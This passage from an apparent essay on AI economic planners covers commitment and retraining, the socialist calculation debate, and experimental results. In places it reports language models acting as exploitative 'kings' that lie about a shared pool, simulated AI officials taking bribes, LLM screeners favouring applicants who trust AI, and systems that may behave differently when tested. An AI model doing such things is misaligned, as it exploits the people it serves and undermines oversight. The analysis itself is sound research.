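An AI planner could also follow a more complicated rule than a legislature could write. A statute that listed every kind of emergency and the right response to each would be unworkable, but software can apply thousands of conditions. In the emergency example, this might bring the planner closer to the best possible rule, including the part that is painful in ordinary years.

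Inspection has limits, however. Nobody can yet read a large neural network's decision rule from its internal numbers, and tests cover only situations the testers thought of. A system might also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

Freezing an AI planner also does not ensure that it will keep its promises. Suppose a country freezes a planner that aims to minimize the public's loss, and lets it choose inflation each year. Anyone who inspects the planner will find that it chooses 2, so its openness only makes people more certain of the bad outcome. To do better, its designers would have to make it keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good at the time. Thompson's patient AI ruler, which limits its own taxes to protect its later income, does not meet this standard, because it would raise them as soon as doing so served its interests better.

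### Whoever can retrain the planner can break its promises

Suppose an AI planner grants a 20-year patent on the smokeless kiln, and the council can order its operators to retrain it. If every brickworks in town wants to copy the kiln, the council has the same temptation to break the patent that the planner would have had. McCallum's objection applies more strongly here than to central banks, since a governor usually has a fixed term and can go to court, while operators may update software every few weeks. People would have little reason to trust an AI planner's promises unless the law made changing the planner at least as hard as removing a governor.

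A compulsory delay would help with some promises. If retraining took effect two years after the council announced it, one-year wage contracts would be safe, but a 20-year patent would be safe only if the new version had to respect every patent the old one had granted. The delay has to last as long as people rely on the promise, or the change has to apply only to new promises.

Another approach is to give some power to the people who received the promise. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib count this among the advantages of democracy. Rulers who fear a revolution can offer to share their wealth, but people have reason to doubt that the offer will outlast the danger. Giving poorer people the vote makes the offer harder to withdraw. Similarly, the town could require the inventors' consent before anyone changed how the planner treats existing patents. But the inventors might then prevent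 the town from fixing a mistake, such as a patent granted for a kiln that doesn't work.

### The power to correct is the power to break a promise

AI systems have faults that their operators need to be able to correct. An operator who can correct the planner can also use that access to break its promises. The harm from giving up this access depends on how long the operators give it up for.

Suppose that a locked planner, which nobody can alter, keeps inflation at zero with a loss of 0 a year. If operators can alter the planner at will, people expect them to use that power, and the loss is 2 a year, as in Barro and Gordon's example. Suppose also that a working planner has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that causes a loss of 30 a year. A fault in the locked planner lasts until the lock expires, while operators can repair the alterable planner after a year.

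| Length of the period | Expected total loss if locked | Expected total loss if operators can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 | 12 |
| 10 years | 16 | 23 |
| 15 years | 34 | 35 |
| 20 years | 59 | 46 |
| 50 years | 327 | 115 |

The benefit of commitment grows in proportion to the length of the lock, but the expected harm from faults grows faster, because a fault that appears early lasts longer under a longer lock. With these invented numbers, a lock of up to about 15 years is worthwhile. A higher chance of faults would shorten that period, and at 5% a year even a five-year lock would do worse than no lock.

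A rule that lets operators repair faults but not break promises is hard to enforce, because anyone who wants to break a promise can call it a fault. A council that wants to copy the kiln can say that the planner was wrong to grant so long a patent, and may be right. King gives an example from the European Union, whose governments had agreed to limit their budget deficits. When France and Germany broke the limits, finance ministers suspended the procedure against them in late 2003, and no outside court was ready to force the ministers to carry it through.

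The town can reduce the conflict by making whoever corrects the planner compensate the people who relied on its promises. If free copying of the kiln would be worth £2 million to the town and the remaining years of the patent are worth £500,000 to the inventor, the town can buy the patent for £500,000 and still gain £1.5 million. The next inventor sees that the first one lost nothing by relying on the promise. Compensation works less well for inflation, because inflation harms almost everyone who holds money or has agreed a wage.

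### Events that nobody foresaw

Besides correcting faults, the power to change a policy lets a planner respond to events nobody foresaw. King argues that committing our successors is undesirable as well as impossible, because we cannot list all the situations they might face and don't want to promise never to learn from experience. He cites the debate over whether the American constitution should let Congress issue paper money. George Mason professed a "mortal hatred" of paper money but did not want to bind the legislature, since he could not foresee every emergency. The convention still removed the power from the text, but Congress issued paper money during the Civil War.

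King favours what he calls constrained discretion, in which the law fixes an institution's purpose and makes it hard to abolish, but leaves it free to change its methods as it learns. For an AI planner, this would mean fixing the aim, such as low inflation, and letting the system revise its methods. But a planner that learns is no longer the one people inspected, so they would have to test it again after each important change and, until each test was done, trust it as they trust a central banker.

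Giving an AI planner better forecasts would not meet King's objection. A system that predicts oil prices well can adapt its policy to them, but a rule written before anyone knew about a new kind of money or weapon contains no response to it. The planner would then have to interpret its rule, and people would again be relying on its judgement.

### When a promise could last too long

King thinks lasting commitment is impossible because no outside enforcer can hold a society to its own decisions. Capable enough AI systems might remove that obstacle. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI systems matching human abilities across the board would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals unchanged far into the future. Computers can store many copies of a goal and correct errors in them, whereas each new generation of officials brings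 its own views to an old constitution. The three authors argued that institutions run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years if they had the power to defend themselves.

An AI planner of that kind could keep its promises, which is the aim of the remedies for time inconsistency, but it would also keep its mistaken ones. The argument is about what the technology might allow, and it depends on AI systems that can reliably follow the intended goal and resist every rival. If designers cannot make the systems follow the intended goal reliably, they might lock in a goal that nobody chose.

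Goldstein and Salib think that people who worry about lock-in underestimate ordinary institutions, such as markets and elections, through which societies have corrected earlier mistakes. They compare these worries to Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in crisis, which he made without anticipating the welfare state. They also note that Standard Oil's early dominance did not last, partly because the American government broke the company up. These precedents are reassuring as long as governments keep the power to intervene, but they are weak evidence about a planner built so that no government could alter it, because Standard Oil had no such protection.

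A town that wants the benefits of commitment without this danger can give every lock an expiry date. King mentions that Thomas Jefferson wanted Americans to rewrite their constitution about every 20 years. In the table above, a 20-year lock is too long even though faults are fairly rare.

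## Can the planner know enough?

A planner that keeps its word can still do harm if it is wrong about the facts. In the brickworks case, an honest treasury that overestimated the smoke damage did worse than one that cared only for revenue. The seventh check is to list the facts the planner is assumed to know and ask how a real planner would learn them. Economists argued over this for decades in the socialist calculation debate, which was about whether a state could run an economy without markets.

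### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920. In a market, a mine owner can compare what a brickworks and a bakery will pay for a tonne of coal. If the state owns all the mines, kilns and ovens, nobody buys or sells them or the coal, so planners have no prices for judging where the coal would do more good. Mises set the planners' motives aside. He wrote that even angels "could not form a socialistic community" if they had only human reason.

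The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could set prices themselves and correct them by trial and error. If kiln operators wanted more coal than the mines produced, the planning board would raise the price, and if coal piled up, the board would lower it. Eventually the board would find the price that a competitive market would have reached.

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that no one person ever has all the facts a planner needs. Each person knows a few of them, and many concern only "the particular circumstances of time and place". Edward Parson of UCLA (2020, in *Max*) gives the example of a shop that sells day-old muffins at half price. In his last reply, published in 1967 after his death, Lange proposed putting the equations on a computer, which would solve them "in less than a second".

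### Computing, gathering and revealing

Lange's computer solves equations, but Hayek was asking where the numbers in them come from. Suppose a town plans two products. A load of bricks takes half a tonne of coal to fire, and a tonne of coal takes a fifth of a load of bricks to line the mine. Builders need 36,000 loads and households need 9,000 tonnes. If b is the output of bricks and c the output of coal, both in thousands, then

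b = 36 + 0.2c and c = 9 + 0.5b.

The answer is 42,000 loads and 30,000 tonnes. A plan for a national economy has millions of such equations. Soviet planners balanced the main products by hand, which took months. *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (Samothrakis, 2024) points out that modern software can find approximate solutions for vastly larger systems. Real factories are harder to plan than this example, because a half-empty kiln burns almost as much coal as a full one, but more computing power helps with that too. Machines have eased computation more than the planner's other difficulties with information, and much of that progress came before recent AI.

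Gathering the facts is harder. The half tonne of coal per load is an average, and a foreman may know that clay dug in a dry week needs less. He may judge the clay by feel and be unable to explain how. Economists call this tacit knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) extends Hayek's point to lawmakers, who need both scientific facts and facts about individual circumstances to write a statute that maximises welfare.

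AI can ease this problem. Sensors can record the moisture of every batch of clay, and software can learn the pattern that the foreman recognises by feel. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI will turn tacit local knowledge into something a head office can use, and that firms will grow larger and local managers will lose autonomy as a result. Parson treats firms such as Amazon, which already direct huge supply chains by algorithm, as evidence that the data for planning production exist. But Amazon can use market prices for lorries and warehouses, which would not exist if a planner had replaced the whole market.

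People may also gain by hiding what they know. Suppose the brickworks manager claims to need 0.6 tonnes of coal per load. The plan then makes the mine dig about 4,800 extra tonnes, and the manager gets about 4,300 spare tonnes to hoard or sell. A faster computer would still produce the wrong plan, because it would use the same false figure. Sensors make this lie harder to tell, but people can find ways to fool them. Gmeiner and Harper mention motorists who put mannequins in their cars to use lanes reserved for vehicles with passengers.

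### Working an example of hidden ability

The optimal tax problem that James Mirrlees posed depends on how much each person could earn, which people gain by hiding. Suppose an able worker produces £20 of goods an hour and a less able one produces £10. Both find each extra hour harder than the last, and the effort of working h hours a week is equivalent to losing h²/2 pounds. With no taxes, the able worker works 20 hours, earns £400 and is £200 better off once we subtract the effort. The less able worker works 10 hours, earns £100 and is £50 better off. A planner wants to make the worse-off of the two as well off as possible.

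If the planner can see ability, it takes £75 a week from the able worker, however much she earns, and gives it to the less able one. Each ends up £125 better off, and neither has a reason to change their hours. If the planner can see only earnings, the able worker can work five hours, earn £100 and claim the £75 herself. She is then £162.50 better off instead of £125, and nobody is left to fund the payment.

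The planner could shrink the transfer to £56.25, so that the able worker gains nothing by pretending to be less able. It does better by offering a larger payment to people who earn only about £57. The less able worker gives up hours that were barely worth working. An able worker who copied him would give up earnings she could make with very little effort, so pretending becomes less attractive.

| What the planner can see | Less able worker earns | Transfer | Able worker's gain | Less able worker's gain | Total |
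|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | £100 | £75 | £125 | £125 | £250 |
| Earnings, with nobody's work discouraged | £100 | £56 | £144 | £106 | £250 |
| Earnings, with the best scheme for the less able | £57 | £73 | £127 | £114 | £241 |

An AI system might estimate ability from school results and job histories and get close to the top row. But once people knew that good marks would raise their taxes for life, a bright student would have a reason to fail an exam. The estimates would be most accurate for people whose records were made before anyone expected such a tax, so a government that had promised not to use school records would be tempted to break its promise. A tax on ability also falls on people who do not use that ability, so someone who could be a surgeon but would rather write poetry would owe the surgeon's tax.

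### Parson's Max

Some people think AI has settled the old debate in the planners' favour. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) quotes Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, as claiming that big data will let us "finally achieve a planned economy". To work out what that might involve, Parson imagined an AI system called Max with unlimited computing power and asked what would still go wrong.

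If Max told every firm how much to make, it would fail for the same reason the coal plan did. Managers with discretion and private information could cut quality, skim off materials or mistreat workers. If Max set every price instead, managers could pursue profit as they do now, but Max would have to reconstruct from data the prices that a market produces anyway. Parson therefore prefers what he calls Pigovian Max, which would let buyers and sellers agree on a price, tax or subsidize each sale for its effects on other people, and adjust prices to take away monopoly profits.

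The brickworks example shows how much this could be worth. Suppose the £20 of smoke damage per load is the average for two works, one upwind of the town, which does £35 of damage per load, and one downwind, which does £5. A treasury that knows only the average would charge both works £20 a load. Builders would buy equally from both, and welfare would be £800,000. Max would charge each works for its own damage. If the downwind works could supply everyone, builders would buy 55,000 loads there at £45, and welfare would be about £1,510,000.

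Parson calls data the weakest link in his thought experiment. Even Pigovian Max has to know how much people value clean air, which they do not buy directly. Traders who expect Max to adjust their price might misreport what they agreed. Parson assumes that sensors, rewards for honest reporting and penalties for lying can keep the problem of tacit knowledge manageable, but he concedes that others may disagree.

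Samothrakis is more cautious, although he wants more planning. If planners used tables of what each industry needed in 2023, he argues, they could at best deliver a perfect 2023 economy in 2030, because they would be using equations to choose quantities of existing products. He therefore proposes a planning institution that works alongside the market and borrows from AI research on systems that learn by acting. Parson and Samothrakis both keep a market, so the optimistic case is much stronger for AI that corrects markets than for AI that replaces them.

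### The sceptics

Gmeiner and Harper think a planner's data would be too unreliable. A wrong figure for coal distorts the plan for bricks, which distorts the next round of data, and the error grows along the supply chain. They admit that markets waste a great deal. About 40% of new consumer products fail, and about half of new American firms close within five years. But a firm that loses money has to stop, whereas a planner needs some other way to notice its mistakes. An AI system that enforces a plan might also treat the inventor of a new kiln as an anomaly to correct.

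They add that even perfect information would not reveal the best use of resources, because a planner starts from goals and not from market prices. For example, it would need a rule for whether to buy a very expensive drug that extends a dying patient's life by two months. This objection is weaker as a claim about what the planner can know, because a planner with a complete objective could calculate the trade-off, much as Lange said. The difficulty is in agreeing on the objective.

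Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, tries to prove that planning has limits no technology could remove. He thinks Mises and Hayek left room for the reply that planning is only impractical for now. In his example, Sarah needs a car, and a planner would have to know both her bank balance and that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount. His main argument is that markets depend on entrepreneurs, who set new goals for themselves, while AI systems and public bodies only pursue goals that others have given them.

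Martinelli's proof depends on whether an AI system can set new goals. That is a question about technology, so the proof has the weakness he wanted to remove. His standard is also very demanding, since the planner must give each person the exact car they would have chosen in a free market. He says his argument does not cover governments that intervene in parts of a market, which is what a town does when it taxes bricks.

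### Could a perfect planner beat the market?

Goldstein and Salib distinguish aggregating information, or combining what people have already disclosed, from eliciting it, or getting them to disclose it. They accept that AI will help with aggregating but doubt that it can replace markets for eliciting, because people show what they want by choosing among real goods at real prices. On a stronger view, which they trace to Hayek, the information does not exist until people choose. For example, a builder may have no idea whether he would switch to timber if bricks cost £60 until he faces that price. A planner could experiment with prices, as online shops do, but it would then be using a market to learn.

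They also ask whether a planner that had solved this problem would do any better than a market. Suppose a superintelligent AI has all the relevant information and the sole goal of maximising welfare, in a world with nothing left to invent. Under the right conditions, a competitive market produces a Pareto efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Economists have also proved that a market can reach any such outcome if the government first makes suitable lump-sum transfers, payments that do not depend on what people do. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the planner could at best reach the same result at a lower running cost.

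The efficiency result requires that nobody can move prices, that a market exists for everything people care about, and that buyers and sellers know what they are trading. The smoke has no market, so the town with no tax ends up £200,000 short of the best result. Goldstein and Salib answer that liberal governments can correct such failures with taxes and antitrust law, and that AI may make harms easier to measure. But a government that measured every harm and set every corrective tax would be doing the job of Pigovian Max. The remaining disagreement would mostly be about who decides what to produce.

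The claim that a market can reach any efficient outcome also assumes that firms have no large economies of scale and that the government can make the lump-sum transfers. In the two-worker example, the £75 tied to ability is such a transfer. A government that sees only earnings cannot collect it, so a market with an ordinary income tax leaves the less able worker £114 better off, while a planner that knew everyone's ability could raise that to £125. Goldstein and Salib's argument therefore holds only if the government working alongside the market knows as much as the planner would. They also point out that efficiency concerns what people prefer, which on some theories differs from what is good for them.

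### When the planner's ignorance protects people

Crampton and Farrant, in *Relaxing Benevolence*, argue that a self-interested planner does more harm the more it knows. Both sides of the calculation debate had assumed that a planner who knows more does more good. To reproduce what a market would do, a planner must know how much each person values each good and the lowest wage each would accept for each job. A self-interested planner with that knowledge can charge each buyer the most they would pay and give each worker the least they would take. Output is as high as in a perfect market, but the planner keeps practically all the gains.

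Suppose 100 people each want one unit of a good that costs nothing to make. The most each would pay ranges evenly from £100 down to nothing, so the units are worth £5,000 in total. A benevolent planner needs to raise £1,250, while a self-interested ruler takes as much as possible.

| Ruler | What the ruler knows | Ruler collects | Buyers keep | Lost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Only the range of valuations | £2,500 | £1,250 | £1,250 |
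| Self-interested | Each person's valuation | £5,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Benevolent | Only the range of valuations | £1,250 | £3,643 | £107 |
| Benevolent | Each person's valuation | £1,250 | £3,750 | £0 |

If the planner knows each person's valuation, the buyers are £107 better off when the planner is benevolent and £1,250 worse off when it is self-interested. They gain on average only if the chance that the planner is benevolent is above about 92%. If the planner had to raise £2,500, ordinary taxes would do much more damage, and the threshold would fall to 50%. Better information about individuals is therefore least worth the risk where ordinary taxes already work well.

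Crampton and Farrant rank four kinds of planner from worst to best for the population, and the table's figures for what buyers keep follow the same order. A self-interested planner who can calculate is the worst. A self-interested planner who cannot calculate is less bad because he has to settle for cruder taxes, as Olson's stationary bandit does. A benevolent planner who cannot calculate is better still, since he will see the damage and hand the economy back to the market. A benevolent planner who can calculate is the best.

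Olson's account of Stalin's taxes is an example of partial knowledge. Stalin put very heavy taxes on the earnings workers would have made anyway but took little or nothing from extra earnings, so people still had a reason to work more. Olson thought this let Stalin take a larger share of national output than any earlier government. With better information, Stalin could have judged more exactly which earnings he could take without discouraging work.

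Information also affects who rules. Crampton and Farrant imagine Stalin competing for the planner's job with one of Plato's Guardians, the selfless rulers of the *Republic*. Stalin will spend up to as much as he could extract in office, and the Guardian, who would extract much less, cannot match him. Even a Guardian already in office would have to take everything from the people to hold Stalin off. In the contest model, two equally selfish rivals for control of the 100 buyers would spend £1,250 between them if the winner could charge only one price, and £2,500 if the winner knew every buyer's valuation.

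Crampton and Farrant could conceive of only one exception, a planner too stupid to give up when planning failed but clever enough to use a good plan if one became available. They expected a kind planner to abandon planning out of pity for the population, and a planner who wanted only wealth to abandon it because famine cut his income. They accepted that a ruler might continue if starvation served his political ends. Lenin's grain requisitioning, for example, helped him in his war against the kulaks, the richer peasants, and he dropped it when famine threatened his regime. But they thought better calculation would only help such a ruler starve his enemies more effectively.

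They are too confident that there is only one exception. Ignorance limits what a ruler can take on purpose, but it can also lead him to do more harm by mistake. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, the state collected grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved before the government changed course. Mao was hardly a benevolent planner, but accurate figures might still have saved many lives.

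### What to let a government know

Because a government that acquires strong AI is neither Stalin nor a Guardian, the effect of the AI depends on what it lets the government learn. The brickworks treasury could use AI to measure smoke or to estimate what each builder would pay for each load. If an honest treasury had put the damage at £50 a load, measuring the damage correctly would raise the town's welfare from £350,000 to £800,000. A treasury that wanted only revenue would ignore the measurement and keep charging £30.

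Estimates of what each builder would pay don't help the honest treasury set the right tax, but a treasury that wanted only revenue could use them to charge a different tax on every load. It would collect £1,800,000 instead of £900,000 and leave the builders no gain from buying. The treasury's ignorance about the builders had also been protecting the neighbours, because the new taxes would no longer discourage sales. Builders would buy 60,000 loads again, and the smoke damage would double to £1,200,000.

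Governments should therefore first use AI to measure harms such as smoke, leaky pipes or dangerous drugs, because a selfish official gains little from knowing about them. Information about individuals needs more caution, because the same fact can sometimes be used to help people or to exploit them. An estimate of ability could help the less able worker in the Mirrlees example, or it could tell a ruler how much he can take from each person. Parson saw the same danger in Max, which could use its individual prices to reduce inequality or to punish people with unpopular beliefs.

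A government also passes its systems on to the next one. Suppose each new government has a 2% chance of being self-interested, and that a self-interested government never gives up power. In the example of the 100 buyers, letting the government know each person's valuation is worth the risk for a single term, because the buyers start to lose only when the chance of a self-interested government exceeds about 8%. Over ten terms, a self-interested government would be in power about 10% of the time on average, which is above that threshold. A law requiring each government to delete its estimates before an election would reduce the risk, if someone outside the government could check that it had complied.

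## What experiments with AI planners have shown

Researchers have used AI systems as planners in simulated economies and online games. In each case, someone specified an objective, the AI system chose a policy, and real or simulated citizens responded to it. We can therefore check some of the five premises against experimental results as well as arguments.

### Taxes learned in a simulated economy

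*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a small economy in which workers gather stone and wood, trade them and build houses for money. Some workers earn more from building than others. A planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the workers. It can see trades but not skills, much like Mirrlees's planner, who sees only earnings. The workers and the planner are neural networks that learn by trial and error to raise their scores. A worker's score rises with money and falls with effort, and the planner's score is social welfare.

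The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001, which calculates taxes from the spread of incomes and from how strongly people respond to tax. In its simplest form, the rate on top incomes that raises the most money is

1 / (1 + a × e),

where e is the elasticity, the percentage by which incomes rise when people keep 1% more of each extra pound, and a is a number that is larger when very high incomes are rarer. If a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a top rate of 36% and an elasticity of 3 gives 14%.

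In the simulated world, a standard statistical estimate of the elasticity was about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare with an elasticity of about 3. Much of the gap arose because workers' incomes depended on one another. When a higher tax discouraged the best builder, he bought fewer materials, their price fell, and the gatherers earned less even though their own tax rates had not changed. Zheng and colleagues used the higher figure in their comparison, which favored the formula, since a real government would have only the estimate.

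When the AI planner's goal was the workers' total well-being, with more weight on those with low incomes, it beat the Saez formula by over 8% with four workers and by 2% with ten. When its goal was equality multiplied by output, it won by over 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten. The researchers chose both goals, and the choice affected which taxes scored best. The Saez formula always beat a version of the American federal income tax on well-being, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by output.

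People responded differently from the simulated workers. In an earlier version of the work, Parkes, Socher and colleagues (2020) reported that the AI planner improved the trade-off between equality and output by 16% in simulation. When people recruited online played the game, the planner's taxes did only about as well as the formula's on that trade-off, but better on welfare weighted towards people with low incomes.

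The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax. The AI planner tended to tax middle incomes at the highest rates and higher incomes at lower rates. Suppose the rate is zero up to 39 coins, 50% between 39 and 160, and 10% above that. A builder who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 121 coins in tax. If she earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other, she pays 76.5. High earners in the simulation shifted income between years in a similar way, but the planner still beat the formula.

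Zheng and colleagues said their results were not ready for use as real policy. They also warned that someone could use a future version of the AI system to increase inequality and hide that decision behind its results. The builders in the brickworks town would do this if they quietly raised the weight on their own pounds.

### A rule trained on votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a planner to win votes rather than to maximize a measure of welfare they had chosen. In their online game, four players receive coins in each round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

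Suppose one player has 10 coins and puts in 5, and the other three have 2 each. Two of them put in both coins and the third puts in none. The fund grows from 9 coins to 14.4. The table shows what each player would receive under three rules used for comparison.

| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player who put in 5 of 10 | Poor player who put in 2 of 2 | Poor player who put in nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
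| Equally | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| By the number of coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| By the share of their own coins put in | 2.9 | 5.8 | 0 |

Dividing the pot equally rewards the player who put in nothing, and contributions fell over time under this rule. Dividing it by the number of coins each player put in keeps the rich player far ahead. If it is divided by the share of their own coins that players put in, a poor player's sacrifice counts as much as a rich player's, but here the rich player gets back less than he put in.

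The researchers trained neural networks to imitate the choices and votes of earlier human players, then trained the planner to win their simulated votes. New human players tried the planner's rule and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which to play again for money. The planner's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal division, 60.8% against division by coins and 54.5% against division by share. In the most unequal groups, it won only 47.4% against division by share, which was too close to half to show a preference either way. The planner's rule also won 63.3% against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote.

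The planner's rule resembled division by share, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. Koster and colleagues trained a second planner on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. When players' coins were unequal, this planner gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost as well. Overall, 57.2% of players preferred the planner trained on human choices. A rich player who can keep his coins has some of the protection that Thompson's zinc owners have if they can move away.

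Koster and colleagues accepted that a planner trained on votes could favour a majority over a minority. They also rejected "AI government" and saw their method as a way to design rules that elected people could adopt or refuse. A later experiment suggests that this division of labour is practical. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained a planner to share out a common resource among human players, who could give some back or keep it all. Players gained more in total under the planner than under the standard rules. The researchers then studied the planner's choices and wrote a simple rule that did about as well and was more popular. A town with a similar resource to share could enact such a rule and would no longer need the planner.

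### Language models as planners

Since 2025, researchers have also tried language models as planners, because the task can be described to them in words. There is still little evidence, and in most of the studies the citizens are simulated too. *LLM Economist* (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as both the planner and the 100 workers it taxed. The planner set seven tax rates, which were again compared with the Saez formula and American federal rates.

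Researchers differ in where they get the planner's objective. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) defines welfare as the sum of everyone's returns and has the planner infer people's private traits. *TaxAgent* (2025) gives the model the incomes and wealth of 50 people and prompts it to adjust tax rates to achieve what it considers "best for society". The welfare function then comes from the model's training and isn't written down, so nobody can check whether the planner is following it.

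Such an objective can also shift for trivial reasons. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested language models that decide who in a group receives work or resources. When the models had to answer briefly, they gave less weight to equality and more to efficiency. Some highly ranked models also favoured members with prestigious profiles but only moderate results. A treasury that shortened its planner's answers to save money might therefore change how much weight the planner gives to a pound going to a builder.

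*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found a different kind of favouritism. Language models that screened job applicants preferred those who expressed trust in AI, even when this was irrelevant to the job, and in the simulations the preference went on to affect how the organisation was governed. Changing the prompt reduced it. A ban on bribes would not stop this favouritism because it involves no payment, and applicants who learned of it could exploit it for free.

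### Language models in power

An experiment by Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, comes closer to Olson's autocrat. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves behind. Whatever remains doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. In one version, three "peasants" may take up to $30 each, and then a "king" sees what remains and may take all of it.

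If the peasants take $12 each, $84 is left in the pool. The king can take it all, which earns him $28 but ends the pool, or leave it, which earns him $21 and lets the pool refill. Over 12 rounds, he would earn $259 by leaving it until the last round and then taking everything, so even a selfish king should wait, as a stationary bandit would. The table compares groups with and without a king, with five runs for each model.

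| Model | Runs lasting all 12 rounds, no king | Runs lasting all 12 rounds, with a king | Average share of the remaining pool the king took each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 96% |

Across 11 models, the share of groups that lasted fell by an average of 72.7% when a king was added, and by 87.3% when the king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. In the runs Borah shows where the group lasted, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round and then took a large share.

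In a separate test, GPT-4o mini answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, but with a GPT-4o mini king the pool never lasted more than one round, so ignorance does not explain the collapses. The prompts gave each agent a formula for its own earnings and no duty to anyone else, so the experiment does not show that a model told to serve the peasants would exploit them. Borah adapted the game from a laboratory experiment with 280 people, in which giving one person a king's powers also undermined cooperation. GPT-4o's kings behaved most like the human ones, and those of smaller models took three to four times as much.

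Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had language models run simulated governments. Each agent played an institution, such as a treasury, parliament or central bank, and could send others private messages and money. Another language model read the transcripts for corruption and other abuses of office. A run counted as a failure if even one passage was serious enough. The researchers compared three invented constitutions, labelled communist, socialist and federal, which they did not intend as models of real countries.

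| Model | Central planning, concentrated power | Mixed economy, elected parliament | Federal, separated powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5, smallest version | 100% | 70% | 90% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru concluded that the constitution matters more than the model, except for models that fail nearly everywhere, as the larger Qwen versions did. Their figures support this only weakly. The average rates for the best and worst constitutions differ by 45 percentage points, and those for the best and worst models by 43. Each rate in the table comes from 8 to 12 runs, so Claude's 10% is consistent with a true rate anywhere up to about 45%. Vedanta and Kumaraguru credit the mixed economy's low rates to shared authority and oversight, but the federal constitution also had a legislature, courts and an audit office.

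The researchers also use "corruption" to cover more than the officials' own misconduct. One of their examples is a passage in which fuel smugglers bribe transport officers, which may be part of the story the agents were telling and not something any of them did. When people checked 200 passages, they agreed with the judging model on 82% of those it had flagged. The researchers say that light safeguards, such as a charter forbidding bribes, helped in some settings, but every row in their table comparing safeguards is marked as not run.

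Other simulations cannot show whether AI officials would be corrupt, because their designers built the corruption in. *Law in Silico* (2025), for example, uses a "corruption factor" to change court judgments at random. This can still show how citizens react to corrupt courts.

Elections only sometimes help these simulated societies. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) studied groups that elect a leader to manage a shared resource in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. According to *PAVE* (2026), the groups with elected leaders lasted longer and did better than leaderless ones. But *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that when all the agents came from the same model family, the first manager they elected stayed in power indefinitely. Voters who share a model may also share its blind spots.

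In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), groups of five agents could write and vote on laws for a shared fishery, including laws that fined or expelled members. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to feed all five, it made no difference.

### The five premises inside the experiments

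The table sets out what four of the experiments allowed.

| Experiment | Who set the objective | Who could lobby or retrain the planner | Could citizens leave or remove it? | Could it change course after citizens had acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | The researchers | Only the researchers | No, but they could work less | It reset rates yearly, using a rule fixed in training |
| Democratic AI | The researchers chose votes as the goal | Only the researchers | Yes, by voting for the rival or keeping their coins | No, its rule stayed the same |
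| Borah's king | The researchers, who gave it earnings of its own | Nobody | No | Yes, it chose after the peasants had |
| Vedanta and Kumaraguru's officials | The researchers, who wrote each role | Other officials, by message or payment | There were no citizens | Yes, but nobody scored broken promises |

The first two planners had the right motive by design, because they were scored only on welfare or votes. They learned by trying enormous numbers of policies on simulated citizens, a kind of practice no government could arrange. Neither experiment tested whether a planner would keep its objective once people with money at stake could try to change it.

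The planner's promises about tax rates matter little in the AI Economist, because workers cannot build up anything that it could seize by changing the rates. Their skills are fixed, and the planner taxes only each year's income. If workers could train as builders, the planner could gain by raising taxes after they had trained, as a government can by taxing existing savings. Borah's game does have this problem, because peasants who hold back to protect the pool leave more for the king to take.

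### What a good score shows

In *AllotNet* (2026), a planner divided $12 million of aid among 400,000 households from a synthetic population. It achieved 99.4% of the welfare possible for a perfectly informed planner, and 1.38 times as much as a naive division of the money. But the researchers had built the population so that perfect targeting would be worth 1.39 times as much as not targeting. The score measures how much of that built-in gain the planner found, which was nearly all of it. *AllotNet* warns that this is not evidence that the planner would help real households.

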